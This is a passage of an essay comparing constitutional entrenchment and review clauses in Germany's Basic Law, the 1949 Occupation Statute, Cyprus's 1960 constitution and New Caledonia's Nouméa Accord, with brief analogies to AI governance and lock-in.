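Under Article 146, the Basic Law ceases to apply on the day that a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect. IFES's *The Basic Law of the Federal Republic of Germany* (1983) reproduces the article as it stood before unification. The present version, in WIPO's *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany*, adds that the Basic Law now applies to the entire German people, but still allows a new constitution to replace it.

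Lawyers disagree about whether Article 79(3) would limit that new constitution. Those who think it would not distinguish the people who make a constitution from the bodies it creates. On their view, parliament gets its power of amendment from the Basic Law and must respect the limits there, but a people adopting a new constitution uses a power that existed before the Basic Law, so it could, for example, abolish the states.

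Others answer that Article 146 is part of the Basic Law, and that parliament, which reworded it by an ordinary amendment in 1990, could not have used it to grant a freedom that parliament lacked. The article also does not specify who may call a vote, what majority is needed or how a constitution would be drafted. A government that wanted to escape the eternity clause could call a plebiscite and claim to speak for the people, as Hitler did several times.

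In 2009 the judges also raised the argument that dignity, freedom and equality are universal and might bind even a people writing a new constitution. They said the point "need not be decided here", and could leave it open because nobody has yet tried to use Article 146. If the people are bound, there is no lawful way to change the protected principles; otherwise the clause can be undone, but only by a national decision to adopt a new constitution.

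### What the Allies kept in 1949

The Allied powers held complete authority over defeated Germany and meant to return power to a government that did not yet exist. Their foreign ministers settled the terms in Washington in April 1949, in a communiqué reproduced in GHDI's *Decisions of the Conference of the Foreign Ministers* (1949). The three military governors proclaimed the resulting Occupation Statute on 12 May, and it came into force on 21 September, once West Germany had a government. The Allied commissioners wanted to hand over the document in a solemn ceremony, but the first chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, did not think the occasion called for celebration.

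CVCE's *Text of the Occupation Statute of Germany (Bonn, 12 May 1949)* (2003) shows that the federal and state governments received full power to make and apply law, except in fields the Allies reserved, including disarmament, foreign affairs, control of foreign trade and the Ruhr industrial region, and the security of Allied forces. Even in those fields, the Germans could pass laws if they gave notice and the Allies did not object. Other laws took effect after 21 days unless the Allies disapproved them. For a time, amendments to the Basic Law were limited by both the eternity clause and a requirement for express Allied approval.

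The statute also let the Allies take back full authority if they considered it essential to security, to democratic government in Germany or to their international obligations. They had to tell the Germans first and give reasons, but only the Allies could judge whether the reasons were good.

The statute had a clause under which the Allies would review its terms after twelve months, and in any event within eighteen, in the light of experience and "with a view to extending the jurisdiction of the German authorities". The clause did not oblige them to give up any particular power. The statute also set no date for the end of the occupation and no test that West Germany had to pass.

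### The return of power, 1951 to 1990

The eighteen months ended on 21 March 1951. In January and February, the US High Commissioner, John McCloy, exchanged telegrams with Washington about the changes, according to the U.S. State Department's *Revision of the Occupation Statute for Germany*. The Allies issued the revision on 6 March. West Germany could now have a foreign ministry and conduct diplomatic relations, and its laws no longer needed Allied clearance before taking effect.

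Ending the occupation took longer. In May 1952 the Allies signed a treaty that would have restored most of West Germany's sovereignty, but only if a planned European army that included German troops was also approved. In August 1954 the French parliament, in which Germans had no vote, refused to approve the army, so the treaty could not take effect. The governments then brought West Germany into NATO instead, and the occupation ended on 5 May 1955, almost three years after the first treaty was signed.

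The Allies kept their authority over Berlin and over any settlement for Germany as a whole, because the Soviet Union held the east and no peace treaty existed. They also kept surveillance rights until 1968. West Germany could end these rights by itself, by passing a law that gave its own authorities similar powers. This condition ended the rights at the right time for the Allies, whose concern was the safety of their troops. But meeting it meant giving German officials powers of secret surveillance that three constitutional judges considered unlawful.

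In September 1990 the two German states signed a treaty with the four wartime Allies, including the Soviet Union, that ended all remaining Allied rights. The four powers suspended those rights from 3 October, the day of unification, and the treaty took full effect in March 1991. This last stage of the handover required rival powers to agree, and nobody could have set a date for that in 1949.

### Unification without a new constitution

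The Basic Law offered two routes to unification. Under Article 146, the whole German people could adopt a new constitution. Under the old Article 23, the Basic Law applied at first in the western states and would take effect in other parts of Germany when they joined. The Saarland, which had been under French control, joined that way in 1957.

East Germany used Article 23. In March 1990 an alliance of parties that wanted rapid unification won its election. The economy was failing, thousands of people were moving west, and nobody knew how long the Soviet government would keep consenting. Accession needed only a vote of the East German parliament and a treaty on the details, and it left West Germany's constitution and alliances in place. A constitutional assembly would have taken longer and could have reopened both. East German civil rights groups objected that their people would be entering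 a state they had no part in designing, but the parliament voted in August to join on 3 October.

Parliament then removed the old Article 23, since no further part of Germany was left to join. The unification treaty recommended that the new parliament consider, within two years, changes to the Basic Law and a possible use of Article 146. A commission discussed the matter, parliament made modest amendments in 1994, and no referendum took place. The Allied review clause had also set a deadline, but it committed the Allies to a review and stated which way the terms should move. The 1990 recommendation obliged nobody to act, and the western parties that dominated the new parliament were content with the Basic Law. The provisional text became permanent because replacing it required a new decision, and those who could have started the process saw little reason to. Many Germans were also content,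 so the missing vote may have done little harm.

The unification treaty let East German law depart from the Basic Law for a time, but Kommers, in *German Constitutionalism*, notes that these departures had to be compatible with the principles protected by the eternity clause, Article 79(3). Parliament also wrote into the Basic Law that owners could not recover land taken in the Soviet zone between 1945 and 1949. Fourteen former owners challenged this in court, and in 1991 the judges held that the eternity clause did not cover takings by a foreign power before the Basic Law existed. Five years later, former owners argued that it was unequal to return land taken after 1949 but not theirs. The court replied that the article on equality is not among those the clause protects.

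### How much each lock achieved

Nobody can say whether the eternity clause has prevented a dictatorship. Since 1949 no party that wanted to end democracy has come near a two-thirds majority in both houses, so the situation the clause's drafters feared has never arisen. Its visible effects are smaller. It gave people grounds to challenge two surveillance measures, which the judges then limited, and it helped delay a European treaty until parliament had secured its rights. It has done little damage, largely because it covers so little detail. Cyprus, which made whole articles of its constitution unamendable in 1960, fared much worse.

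The Occupation Statute worked quickly by comparison. The Allies held their review on time, returned most powers within six years and never used their right to take back full authority. It is less clear how much of this was due to the review clause. The Cold War had given the Allies a reason to want a strong West Germany, and the United States was pressing for German rearmament, so the Allies would probably have loosened their control even without a deadline. But the clause did give the Germans a fixed time to ask for more powers, and it put the burden on the Allies to explain any refusal.

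The Allies' promise to review their powers within eighteen months could not have forced them to leave. They decided for themselves whether they had reason to stay, and their armies were in the country. An AI project that promised only such a review would be asking for the same trust, without a Cold War to make giving up power attractive.

### The judges' last word

Parliament can usually amend the constitution to overturn a constitutional court ruling that the public rejects, but no amendment can overturn a ruling on Article 79(3). Scholtes quotes the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg, who argues that making a principle unamendable does not stop it from changing but "shifts the locus of this change away from legislatures and toward the judiciary". The German cases support her argument, since the protected principles grew between 1970 and 2009 without any vote in parliament.

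Scholtes adds that the court now has a reason to keep expanding what the eternity clause protects, because each challenge to a European law under the clause gives the judges an opportunity to put another subject beyond parliament's reach. He also doubts that a decision made in 1949 should outrank everything elected parliaments have decided since. The court says that the German people set the limit, but they never voted on the Basic Law. An assembly drafted it and the state parliaments approved it, with the consent of the occupying powers.

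Defenders of the clause can point out that the court has been restrained, mostly using its power to interpret amendments rather than annul them. They can also question who would decide in the court's place. Turkey's 1982 constitution makes its first three articles unamendable but bars the constitutional court from reviewing the content of amendments. Gözler concludes that only the body with the power to amend can determine what the limits mean. On that reading, a parliament that wanted to break the limits would decide for itself whether it was doing so.

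Judges on Germany's constitutional court serve a single twelve-year term, and parliament elects their successors, so new judges can correct a mistaken interpretation. *AGI and Lock-in* describes AI copies that would settle unclear cases. These copies would never retire, so their mistakes would not be corrected through turnover.

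## Cyprus in 1960: independence under articles no one could amend

Cyprus became independent from Britain on 16 August 1960 under a constitution with 48 articles that can never be amended, by the count in a consolidated text of the *Constitution of the Republic of Cyprus*. Germany's eternity clause protects a few broad principles, but the Cypriot articles also fix details such as how government jobs are divided between the two ethnic communities. Greece, Turkey and Britain guaranteed the arrangement by treaty. The two communities governed together for a little over three years before fighting broke out, and the constitution has not worked as written since.

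### Terms settled in Zurich and London

The 1960 census counted 442,521 Greek Cypriots and 104,350 Turkish Cypriots. They lived all over the island, often in the same towns, but had separate religions, schools and marriage laws. In 1955 Greek Cypriots began an armed revolt against British rule. The revolt aimed more at union with Greece, known as enosis, than at independence, according to the UN mediator Galo Plaza's *Report of the United Nations Mediator on Cyprus to the Secretary-General* (1965). Turkish Cypriot leaders feared Greek rule and came to demand partition.

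The prime ministers of Greece and Turkey met in Zurich and agreed on 11 February 1959 on the main points of a plan for an independent Cypriot republic that could neither join another state nor split. Britain and representatives of the two Cypriot communities accepted the documents in London eight days later. The Greek Cypriot leader, Archbishop Makarios, later said that he could only sign them as they stood or reject them, and that he had feared what would follow a rejection.

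Cypriots from both communities then sat with Greek and Turkish officials on the commission that drafted the constitution, but they had to work within basic rules that other governments had already agreed. No elected assembly approved the result, and no referendum took place. Britain kept two military bases, which lie outside the republic's territory.

### What nobody could amend

Under Article 182 of the 1960 constitution, nobody may vary, add to or repeal the "basic Articles", which are the provisions taken from the Zurich agreement (ICL, *Cyprus Constitution*). Parliament can amend other articles only if two thirds of its Greek Cypriot members and two thirds of its Turkish Cypriot members vote in favour.

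The drafters left few other ways around the unamendable articles. Where the text was ambiguous, the Supreme Constitutional Court had to interpret it with regard to the "letter and spirit" of the Zurich and London agreements. In an emergency the government could suspend certain individual rights, such as freedom of movement, but not the rules on how the two communities shared power. Either the president or the vice-president could veto the declaration of an emergency.

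The *Treaty of Guarantee* (1960) also locked in the settlement from outside the constitution. Cyprus agreed to respect its constitution and to ban any activity promoting partition or union with another state. Greece, Turkey and Britain guaranteed the order that the basic articles created. If someone breached the treaty, the three would consult. If they could not act together, each reserved the right to act alone "with the sole aim of re-establishing the state of affairs" that the treaty had created. The treaty did not define "action" or name anyone to judge whether a breach had occurred. A separate alliance allowed Greece to station 950 soldiers on the island and Turkey 650.

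### Four rules that led to deadlock

The constitution required a Greek Cypriot president and a Turkish Cypriot vice-president, each elected by his own community. Seven ministers were Greek Cypriots and three were Turkish Cypriots. Four of the rules based on this division caused most of the trouble.

One article reserved 30% of public service posts for Turkish Cypriots, who made up about 18% of the population. Greek Cypriots thought this unfair. Turkish Cypriots complained that the government was not honouring the ratio and accused it of discrimination.

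The president and vice-president also each had a final veto over most decisions on foreign affairs and some on defence and security. When the ministers voted to build the new army from mixed units, Vice-President Fazil Kuchuk, who wanted separate units, vetoed the decision. The planned force of 2,000 never took shape.

Tax laws needed separate majorities among the Greek Cypriot and Turkish Cypriot members of parliament. There were 35 Greek Cypriot and 15 Turkish Cypriot members, so eight Turkish Cypriots could defeat a tax that the other 42 members supported. Parliament failed to pass an income tax law. Turkish Cypriot members withheld their votes partly to press for faster hiring under the 70:30 rule, using a safeguard against unfair taxes as a bargaining tool in a different dispute.

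The fourth rule required separate Greek and Turkish municipalities in the five largest towns. The president and vice-president had to agree on the boundaries and never did. Each side then tried to settle the matter alone, and in April 1963 the Supreme Constitutional Court struck down both sides' measures. Its neutral president, the German lawyer Ernst Forsthoff, resigned soon afterwards. Plaza noted that such a court could resolve questions of interpretation but not political differences.

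The article on municipalities did contain a review clause, which required the president and vice-president to consider within four years, by August 1964, whether the separation should continue. The review depended on the same two men who could not agree on a boundary, whereas in West Germany the Allies could loosen their own controls after a review.

### Thirteen proposals and the December fighting

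On 30 November 1963 Makarios published thirteen proposed amendments. They would have abolished both vetoes and the separate majorities, merged the municipalities and the courts, and let the public appointments commission decide by simple majority. The fixed shares of jobs would have moved gradually towards the population ratio, which he put at about 81 to 19. Makarios argued that the existing rules obstructed the state and pushed the two communities further apart.

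Many of these changes would have altered basic articles, so no lawful procedure could have adopted them even with Turkish Cypriot support, which they did not have. The Turkish Cypriots' elected chamber, which ran their schools and religious affairs, replied that Greek Cypriots had never tried to apply the constitution in good faith, and that every proposal attacked the parts recognising Turkish Cypriots as a community.

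Fighting began in Nicosia on 21 December. Turkish Cypriot ministers, members of parliament and officials stopped going to work, and the two sides still dispute whether these people withdrew or Greek Cypriots forced them out. At a conference in London in January, Greek Cypriots demanded majority rule and an end to the treaties, while Turkish Cypriots wanted the communities physically separated. On 4 March 1964 the UN Security Council recommended creating a peacekeeping force and appointing a mediator.

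The remaining members of parliament passed laws that they had no constitutional power to pass alone. They introduced conscription and a national guard, changed the tax system and unified the municipalities. Makarios declared the military alliance over because Turkish troops had not returned to their barracks. In August the Turkish air force intervened during fighting in the north-west. Plaza estimated that by March 1965 between a third and a half of Turkish Cypriots lived in areas the government did not control.

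### The doctrine of necessity

The fighting also left Cyprus without working top courts. The constitution had created two, each with judges from both communities and a neutral president. In July 1964 parliament, without its Turkish Cypriot members, merged them into a single Supreme Court, and a bail case soon tested whether the new court was lawful.

In April government forces had arrested four Turkish Cypriots aged 17 to 23, a barman, a mason, a blacksmith and a shepherd, who were carrying loaded rifles in the mountains near Kyrenia. The charges included trying to overthrow the government. A district judge granted them bail, and the attorney-general appealed. Their lawyer answered that the new court did not legally exist. He argued that the merger broke the constitution's rules on the courts, and that the government had neither promulgated the law properly nor published it in Turkish, according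 to the Supreme Court of Cyprus' *The Attorney-General of the Republic v. Mustafa Ibrahim and Others* (1964).

The attorney-general replied that if the law was void, so was the court, which then had no authority to declare anything void. Judge Vassiliades rejected this and held that a court must decide every question in a case before it, including whether it lawfully exists. On 10 November he and his two colleagues upheld the merger, holding unanimously that the constitution contained an unwritten doctrine of necessity. They also revoked the bail.

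One of the three, Judge Josephides, set conditions for using the doctrine. There must be an unavoidable necessity or exceptional circumstances, and no other remedy. The measure must be proportionate and last only as long as the circumstances do.

The ruling is easy to defend as a response to 1964, when the country needed a court of final appeal, but harder to defend as a permanent method of government. Politis' *Doctrine of Necessity Still Underpins Cyprus State, 62 Years On* reports that state institutions still rely on the doctrine, and that legal scholars credit it with preserving the republic but worry about how long it has lasted. The constitution was written to prevent Greek Cypriot members from amending it alone, so even a change to an ordinary article needs the approval of two thirds of the Turkish Cypriot members. The Turkish Cypriot seats have been empty since 1964, and Greek Cypriot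 members have since amended the constitution without them, many times according to IndexMundi's *Cyprus Constitution*.

The doctrine has served as a way to amend the constitution without the consent that lawful amendment required. The judges who adopted it presented it as an exception implied in the constitution, though the text contains no such exception. *The Doctrine of Necessity in Ibrahim, the Material Constitution of Cyprus*, an article from the University of Nicosia, observes that the state survived without Turkish Cypriots in its institutions, although the constitution was, and still is, based on their participation. Some critics accuse Greek Cypriot governments of invoking the doctrine when it suits them and pointing to the unamendable articles when minorities ask for change.

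Kudret Özersay, a Turkish Cypriot scholar, argues in *The Excuse of State Necessity And Its Implications on the Cyprus Conflict* (2004) that the joint government of 1960 had in fact disappeared after December 1963. He attributes the republic's continued international recognition mainly to the ruling and the Security Council resolution of March 1964.

An AI system told to enforce Article 182 literally would have refused to recognise the merged court, leaving Cyprus without a working top court during an armed conflict. But it would also have stopped Greek Cypriot members from removing Turkish Cypriots' safeguards while their seats were empty.

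### The guarantors and the invasion of 1974

The Treaty of Guarantee had disappointed Turkish Cypriots during the first crisis. They told Plaza that others had suspended their treaty rights by force and that the guarantors had not acted as expected. Britain, Greece and Turkey had promised to protect the constitution, but Greece and Turkey backed opposing communities.

On 15 July 1974 officers of the Cypriot National Guard, backed by Greece's military government, overthrew Makarios and replaced him with Nikos Sampson, a supporter of union with Greece. Greece, a guarantor, had thus attacked the order it had promised to protect. Turkey invaded five days later, citing its right of action under Article IV, according to Wikipedia's *Treaty of Guarantee (1960)*. The coup collapsed within days, but Turkish forces advanced again in August. *The Cyprus Experience*, a book on the doctrine of necessity,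 puts the occupied area at more than one-third of the republic's territory.

Article IV allowed action only to restore the 1960 arrangement. After August 1974 most Greek Cypriots lived in the south and most Turkish Cypriots in the north, which is close to the partition that the treaty prohibited. In 1983 the north declared itself a separate state, and only Turkey recognises it. According to the encyclopedia entry *Treaty of Guarantee (1960)*, defenders of the intervention reply that it did not change the treaty's order, because the communities were already separate and Greek Cypriot amendments had ended their equality. They have a point about 1964, but a power to re-establish the earlier order does not cover the aftermath of the invasion.

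The Treaty of Guarantee let each guarantor decide for itself when to act and when to stop. As a result, Turkish Cypriots had too little protection in 1963, and Turkey could claim a legal basis in 1974 for going far beyond restoring the 1960 constitutional order.

### Did the rigid text cause the breakdown?

Plaza wrote that the crisis originated in the 1960 treaties and the difficulties of applying them. He refused to say whether the terms were unworkable or one side had sabotaged them, because by 1965 nobody could return to them. The Government of Cyprus (1965) welcomed most of the findings in his report in a statement that April. In letters published as the United Nations' *Exchange of Letters Between Permanent Representative of Turkey and the Secretary-General* (1965), Turkey complained that he had exceeded his mandate by giving his own views on the substance of a settlement. Plaza resigned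 at the end of the year.

Greek Cypriots have the stronger argument about the design. The rules required the two communities to agree on almost every important matter and provided no way to proceed if they didn't. They also let either community hold up one decision to win another. A constitution that gave fewer people the power to block decisions would probably have produced fewer crises in its first three years.

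The evidence for hostility is at least as strong. Greek Cypriot leaders kept advocating union with Greece after accepting a constitution that prohibited it. Plaza thought that for many of them "full independence" meant freedom to choose union. Turkish Cypriot leaders returned to physical separation within weeks of the December fighting. Both communities received soldiers and weapons from outside. A 2018 article, *The Cypriot Doctrine of Necessity within the Context of Emergency Discourse*, blames the constitutional crisis on the main political and institutional actors' strategic use of the constitution.

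The deadlocks over tax, the army and municipal boundaries all came from the need for both communities' consent, not from the total ban on changing the basic articles. Agreement between the two sides would have ended each deadlock without an amendment. There is no known case in those three years where both communities wanted to change a basic article and only Article 182 stopped them. If the separate two-thirds majorities had applied to the whole constitution, Turkish Cypriot members would still have rejected Makarios's proposals.

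The total ban on amending the basic articles also did harm because a politician who wanted even a modest change to them had to propose breaking the constitution. Turkish Cypriot leaders could refuse even to discuss such a change, and they did. The two sides had no lawful way to trade, for example, a veto over army organisation for better guarantees on hiring.

Hostility between the two communities would probably have broken most forms of shared government on the island, and Greece and Turkey made that hostility worse. The detailed rules probably hastened the breakdown by giving the two sides so much to fight over. After December 1963, the ban on amendment also meant that any repair would have had to begin outside the law, even if both communities accepted it.

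### What Turkish Cypriots stood to lose

An easier amendment rule would have left the Turkish Cypriot minority with much less protection. Greek Cypriots held 35 of the 50 seats in parliament. Under the two-thirds rule that Germany uses for most amendments, they could have rewritten the constitution with 34 votes and no Turkish Cypriot support.

Under the Greek Cypriot leaders' thirteen proposals, Turkish Cypriots would have lost the vice-president's veto, their separate vote on taxes and electoral law, their own municipalities and over a third of their reserved public service posts. The whole house would have elected parliament's Turkish Cypriot vice-president, so Greek Cypriot members could have chosen him. The Turkish Cypriot chamber would have continued to run schools and religious affairs.

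In May 1964 Greek Cypriots proposed a new constitution with different amendment rules. Most amendments would need two thirds of parliament, then a general election and a majority in the new parliament. Changes to communal rights would need five sixths of the new parliament. If Turkish Cypriots had won seats in proportion to their 18% of the population, they could have narrowly blocked such a change by voting together. But all citizens would have voted on a common roll, with no reserved seats to guarantee that share. The protected rights would have covered matters such as religion but included no veto over the government.

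Plaza took a position between the two communities. He doubted that anyone could keep the minority's special political powers against the will of the majority, and called them a "constitutional oddity". *The Cyprus Question*, a Government of Cyprus booklet, applies that phrase to the 1959 arrangement as a whole but omits Plaza's next point, that nobody could ignore the problem behind the oddity, since the larger community would tend to dominate the smaller. Plaza proposed special safeguards under a UN commissioner for a transitional period. Turkish Cypriots had reason to doubt this solution, because they would still be a minority when the period ended.

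The drafters could have allowed the separate two-thirds majorities to amend every article. Turkish Cypriots would then have kept a veto over changes to their own protections, as American states do over their equal vote in the Senate, and the two communities could have repaired rules that both disliked. But the majority might have used armed men to force Turkish Cypriot members to vote away the safeguards. Under a total ban on amendment, threatening them would have been pointless because their votes could not have changed those articles.

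Greek Cypriots governed without the Turkish Cypriots from 1964, so the total ban on amending the basic articles preserved Turkish Cypriot powers only on paper. The constitution still reserves the vice-presidency for a Turkish Cypriot, but the office is empty.

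## New Caledonia: a referendum held on schedule in December 2021

New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, had looser terms than Cyprus, where nobody could lawfully change the basic articles. Under the Nouméa Accord of 1998, France transferred powers to local institutions in stages, and the people could vote on independence up to three times. The third vote took place on 12 December 2021, during the pandemic. Pro-independence parties asked France to postpone it and boycotted it when France refused. Five years later, New Caledonia still operates under rules written for a twenty-year transition.

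### The vote that never took place in 1998

France took possession of New Caledonia in 1853 and encouraged settlement there. In 1972 Prime Minister Pierre Messmer wrote that only a majority from outside the Pacific could prevent indigenous nationalism. By 1996 the indigenous Kanaks made up 42.5% of the territory's 197,000 people, and residents of European origin 37.1%, according to the United Nations' *Nouvelle-Calédonie* (1998). After years of violence in the 1980s, supporters and opponents of independence signed the Matignon Accords of 1988, which scheduled a vote on independence for 1998.

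Jacques Lafleur, who led the main party opposed to independence, argued from 1991 that ten years was too short for opinions to change before the independence vote due in 1998. The institutions created in 1988 would also expire at the time of that vote, so a divisive result would have left no agreed institutions to replace them. The FLNKS, the main independence coalition, and the French government accepted his proposal to negotiate a settlement and ask voters to approve it instead of voting on independence. All three signed the Nouméa Accord on 5 May 1998, and 72% of voters approved it in November.

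The signatories had cancelled a scheduled vote without a crisis, because everyone with a stake in it agreed. They had put off the question of independence for about twenty years. Rock Wamytan, president of the FLNKS, said at the signing that his side was betting that by then the two camps' aims would no longer be opposed.

### What the accord locked and what it left open

Section 3 of the *Agreement on New Caledonia (Noumea Accord)* (1998) sorted France's powers into groups. Foreign trade, employment law and the primary school curriculum were to pass to New Caledonia at once. Secondary education, civil law and civil defence would follow over the next two terms of the Congress, the territory's 54-seat parliament. France would keep the last group, including defence, justice, public order and the currency, unless the people voted for independence. The Congress could ask, by a three-fifths majority,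 to change the timetable for everything except this last group.

Powers transferred to New Caledonia "may not revert to the State". French law had no way to guarantee that, so Parliament amended the Constitution in 1998. The bill's explanatory statement, on the Assemblée nationale's website, says that local institutions needed to receive powers that France could not delegate to its overseas territories under the existing rules. After the amendment, an ordinary majority in Paris could not reverse the transfers, but Parliament could still do so by amending the Constitution again, which does not require New Caledonia's consent.

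The first vote on independence had to take place by 2018, according to *Le statut de la Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2023) on the official site Vie publique. If voters rejected independence, a third of the Congress could call a second vote, and then a third if they rejected it again. The independence parties held well over a third of the seats, so their opponents couldn't block these further votes. A majority for independence in any of the votes would have been final. The result would apply to the whole territory, so the mostly Kanak north and islands couldn't become independent on their own.

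Under section 5 of the accord, if voters rejected independence in all three referendums, the political partners would meet to examine the situation. The 1998 institutions would stay in force at their latest stage of development, with no going back, until the votes led to the proposed new organisation. Those institutions therefore had no end date. The accord also set no deadline for the meeting, no majority for its decisions and no one to decide if the partners disagreed. *Sortir de l’Accord de Nouméa* (2017), a hostile commentary written before the votes, objected that the "proposed" organisation could only mean independence, so a population that kept refusing it would stay in the transition for ever.

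### Two close votes and a boycott

| Vote | Turnout | For independence | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2018 | 81.0% | 43.3% (60,199 votes) | 56.7% (78,734) |
| 4 October 2020 | 85.7% | 46.7% (71,533) | 53.3% (81,503) |
| 12 December 2021 | 43.9% | 3.5% (2,747) | 96.5% (75,720) |

Independence members of the Congress requested the third vote in April 2021. Under the organic law, the special statute that puts the accord into effect, France then had eighteen months, until October 2022, to hold it. It chose 12 December 2021. Two years earlier, Prime Minister Édouard Philippe had announced that a third vote would not take place between mid-September 2021 and the end of August 2022, to keep it separate from the French presidential election. The December date fell within that period, and some independence leaders objected to it for that reason before the pandemic reached them.

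New Caledonia had kept Covid out almost completely until September 2021. An outbreak that began that month killed about 280 people before the vote, many of them Kanak. Kanak families mourn with long ceremonies that bring whole clans together, and the health rules restricted gatherings. The independence parties said they could not campaign among people who were burying their dead, and asked to postpone the vote to September 2022. In October they told their supporters not to take part.

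Sébastien Lecornu, the minister for the overseas territories, answered that democracies hold their votes on time and that only an uncontrolled epidemic would justify a delay. In November, with infections falling, France's representative in Nouméa confirmed the date. Parties loyal to France also argued that businesses and families had waited long enough.

More supporters of independence stayed away than the 2018 and 2020 results had suggested. Turnout was below 5% in the Loyalty Islands, where almost everyone is Kanak. Votes against independence also fell by nearly 6,000 from 2020, but they still exceeded the number cast for independence that year. A full turnout might therefore well have produced another refusal, though probably a narrow one.

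### Lawful, and still disputed

A group of voters and associations asked the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, to suspend the vote. The court refused five days before polling, finding that the epidemic did not prevent a proper vote. The Customary Senate, a Kanak body created under the accord, then asked the court to annul the result. The court rejected that request on 3 June 2022, holding that neither the epidemic nor the period of mourning had made the vote irregular and that French law required no minimum turnout.

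Defenders of the date also had a point about fairness, because a delay would have helped supporters of independence. Only people who had lived in New Caledonia since 1994, and certain others with close ties to it, could vote on independence. As the years passed, young people from long-established families joined this list, but recent arrivals did not. Support for independence had grown by 3.4 points in the 23 months between the first two votes. Both camps could calculate that at the same pace it would reach about 49% in December 2021 and just over 50% in September 2022, though nothing guaranteed that the growth would continue.

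So France could not have picked a neutral date, but December was the worse choice. A delay of nine months would have given one side a small and uncertain advantage. The December date kept most of that side away from the polls, when the vote was meant to produce an answer that both sides would accept. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls the 2021 vote "disastrous" and describes a deep political impasse since.

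The organic law allowed both the December date and a later one, and an AI system enforcing the eighteen-month limit would have accepted either. The trouble came from the accord, which had no clause setting out when to postpone a vote and who should decide. That left the decision to the French government, which held the power at stake and faced a presidential election four months after the December date.

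Before the vote, the French government published a paper that envisaged a "partially opened" electoral roll and another referendum, on new institutions, in mid-2023, according to The Strategist's *France precipitates abrupt end to Noumea Accord in New Caledonia*. That referendum never took place. The paper treated the accord as lapsing after a third refusal, but section 5 of the accord provided that it would not, and the Council of State advised the government in December 2023 that the 1998 institutions remained in force.

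### A voter roll that aged

Section 5 also kept in force the rules on who could vote for the provincial assemblies, whose members make up the Congress. Kanak leaders had insisted in 1998 on restricting this electoral roll because they feared that new arrivals from France would outvote them in the institutions meant to lead to independence. The accord's wording left some doubt about how strict the restriction was. In 1999 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, read it as letting newcomers vote after ten years' residence, whenever they had arrived. Independence leaders said they had agreed to a closed list. In 2007 Parliament settled the dispute by amending the Constitution to tie the roll to the list drawn up for the November 1998 vote. A report of the French Sénat, the upper house, contains the wording.

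From then on, only people who had settled by 1998, and their descendants, could qualify to vote in provincial elections. Everyone else could still vote for the president, the National Assembly and their town council. In 1999 the provincial rules excluded about 8,000 people, or about 7.5% of voters on the general roll. By 2023 they excluded more than 42,000, or about 19%. Some of these people had been born in New Caledonia. The first children born there to people who arrived after the cut-off turned eighteen in about 2017. Unless a parent qualified, they could not vote for New Caledonia's parliament, even if they had always lived there.

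The restriction was defensible as a temporary measure. In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights accepted an earlier form of it, partly because it belonged to a transition towards self-determination. The rule stayed the same as the transition continued, and its justification weakened each year. The distribution of seats also became outdated. The accord gave the Southern province 32 of the 54 seats in the Congress (59%), but the province now has 75% of the population.

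The government proposed a constitutional amendment in 2024 that would have added about 25,000 people to the provincial electoral roll by admitting anyone born in New Caledonia or resident there for ten years. President Emmanuel Macron offered to hold it back if the local parties reached a wider agreement, but they didn't. Riots broke out on 13 May during the debate in the National Assembly, which passed the bill the following night. The violence killed 14 people and caused more than €2 billion in damage, according to Tahiti Infos' *Nouvelle-Calédonie : la réforme constitutionnelle rejetée en commission à l'Assemblée* (2026). Macron suspended the bill in June and it never took effect.

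Those who wanted to open the roll had a strong democratic case, and in retrospect the Kanak leaders who defended the closed roll had an equally strong case about procedure. The roll was the independence movement's main protection in a bargain whose other terms had not yet been replaced. Parliament had frozen the roll in 2007 at the movement's request, and in 2024 it tried to unfreeze it against the movement's will. The French Constitution allowed both steps, so the lock gave Kanaks much less protection from legislators in Paris than from voters in Nouméa.

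### The Bougival agreement

In July 2025, after talks at Bougival near Paris, almost 20 politicians signed a new agreement and promised to defend its text as it stood, according to Te Ao Māori News' *New Caledonia's political parties commit to historic deal in France* (2025). The agreement would have created a "State of New Caledonia" within the French Constitution, which would have had its own nationality and could have taken over sovereign powers such as justice, police and currency. Newcomers would have gained the right to vote in provincial elections after fifteen years of residence, or ten from 2031. FLNKS delegates signed the text, but Public Sénat's *Nouvelle-Calédonie : le projet de loi constitutionnelle passe l'étape du Sénat* reports that the FLNKS rejected it in August because it promised no new referendum on independence.

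France and the other parties went ahead, and in January 2026 they added the Élysée-Oudinot accord without the FLNKS. Islands Business' *New Caledonia agreement signed in Paris* quotes a clause saying that if New Caledonia ever took over all of France's sovereign powers, "the partners would meet to discuss the implications". The 1998 Nouméa Accord had also left its hardest question to a future meeting.

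Chauchat (2026), in *Lecture introductive de la situation politique en Kanaky–Nouvelle-Calédonie*, sees the Bougival accord as a return to the French policy of assimilation and a break with the power-sharing of 1998. Naïma Moutchou, the overseas minister, stressed that five of the six local political forces supported the process. Both claims can be true, but the sixth force was the main movement of the Kanak people, whose consent the 1998 accord had sought.

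The Senate passed the constitutional bill by 215 votes to 41 in February. In the National Assembly, where the government had no majority, the left opposed it because of the FLNKS's refusal, and the far-right National Rally also opposed it. Deputies rejected it on 2 April, according to DNC's *Le Palika et l'UNI à la peine*. The bill would have organised a local referendum on the agreement before the end of July, so that referendum did not happen.

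### Where things stood at the end of 2026

Parliament had postponed the provincial elections three times since May 2024, and the bill would have postponed them again. After its defeat, the government turned to a smaller change. On 20 May Parliament passed an organic law that added about 10,500 people born in New Caledonia to the provincial roll, with 386 votes to 127 in the National Assembly (El Baghouani, 2026, *France : le Parlement adopte l’élargissement du corps électoral en Nouvelle-Calédonie*). The law did not admit long-term residents born elsewhere. Opponents again complained that Parliament was acting without a general agreement among the local parties. This time the change took effect, and the vote was calm.

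The elections took place on 28 June, with 2,400 police and gendarmes on duty. According to Decloitre (2026), in *Official results confirmed for New Caledonia’s provincial elections*, the main loyalist alliance won 24 of the 54 seats in the Congress. The independence parties won 26, including 16 for the FLNKS, and a small centrist party won the remaining four, which gave it the balance of power. The alliance of independence parties that had signed the Bougival agreement and stood by it fell from 12 seats to seven, and one of its members, the UPM, now treats the agreement as finished.

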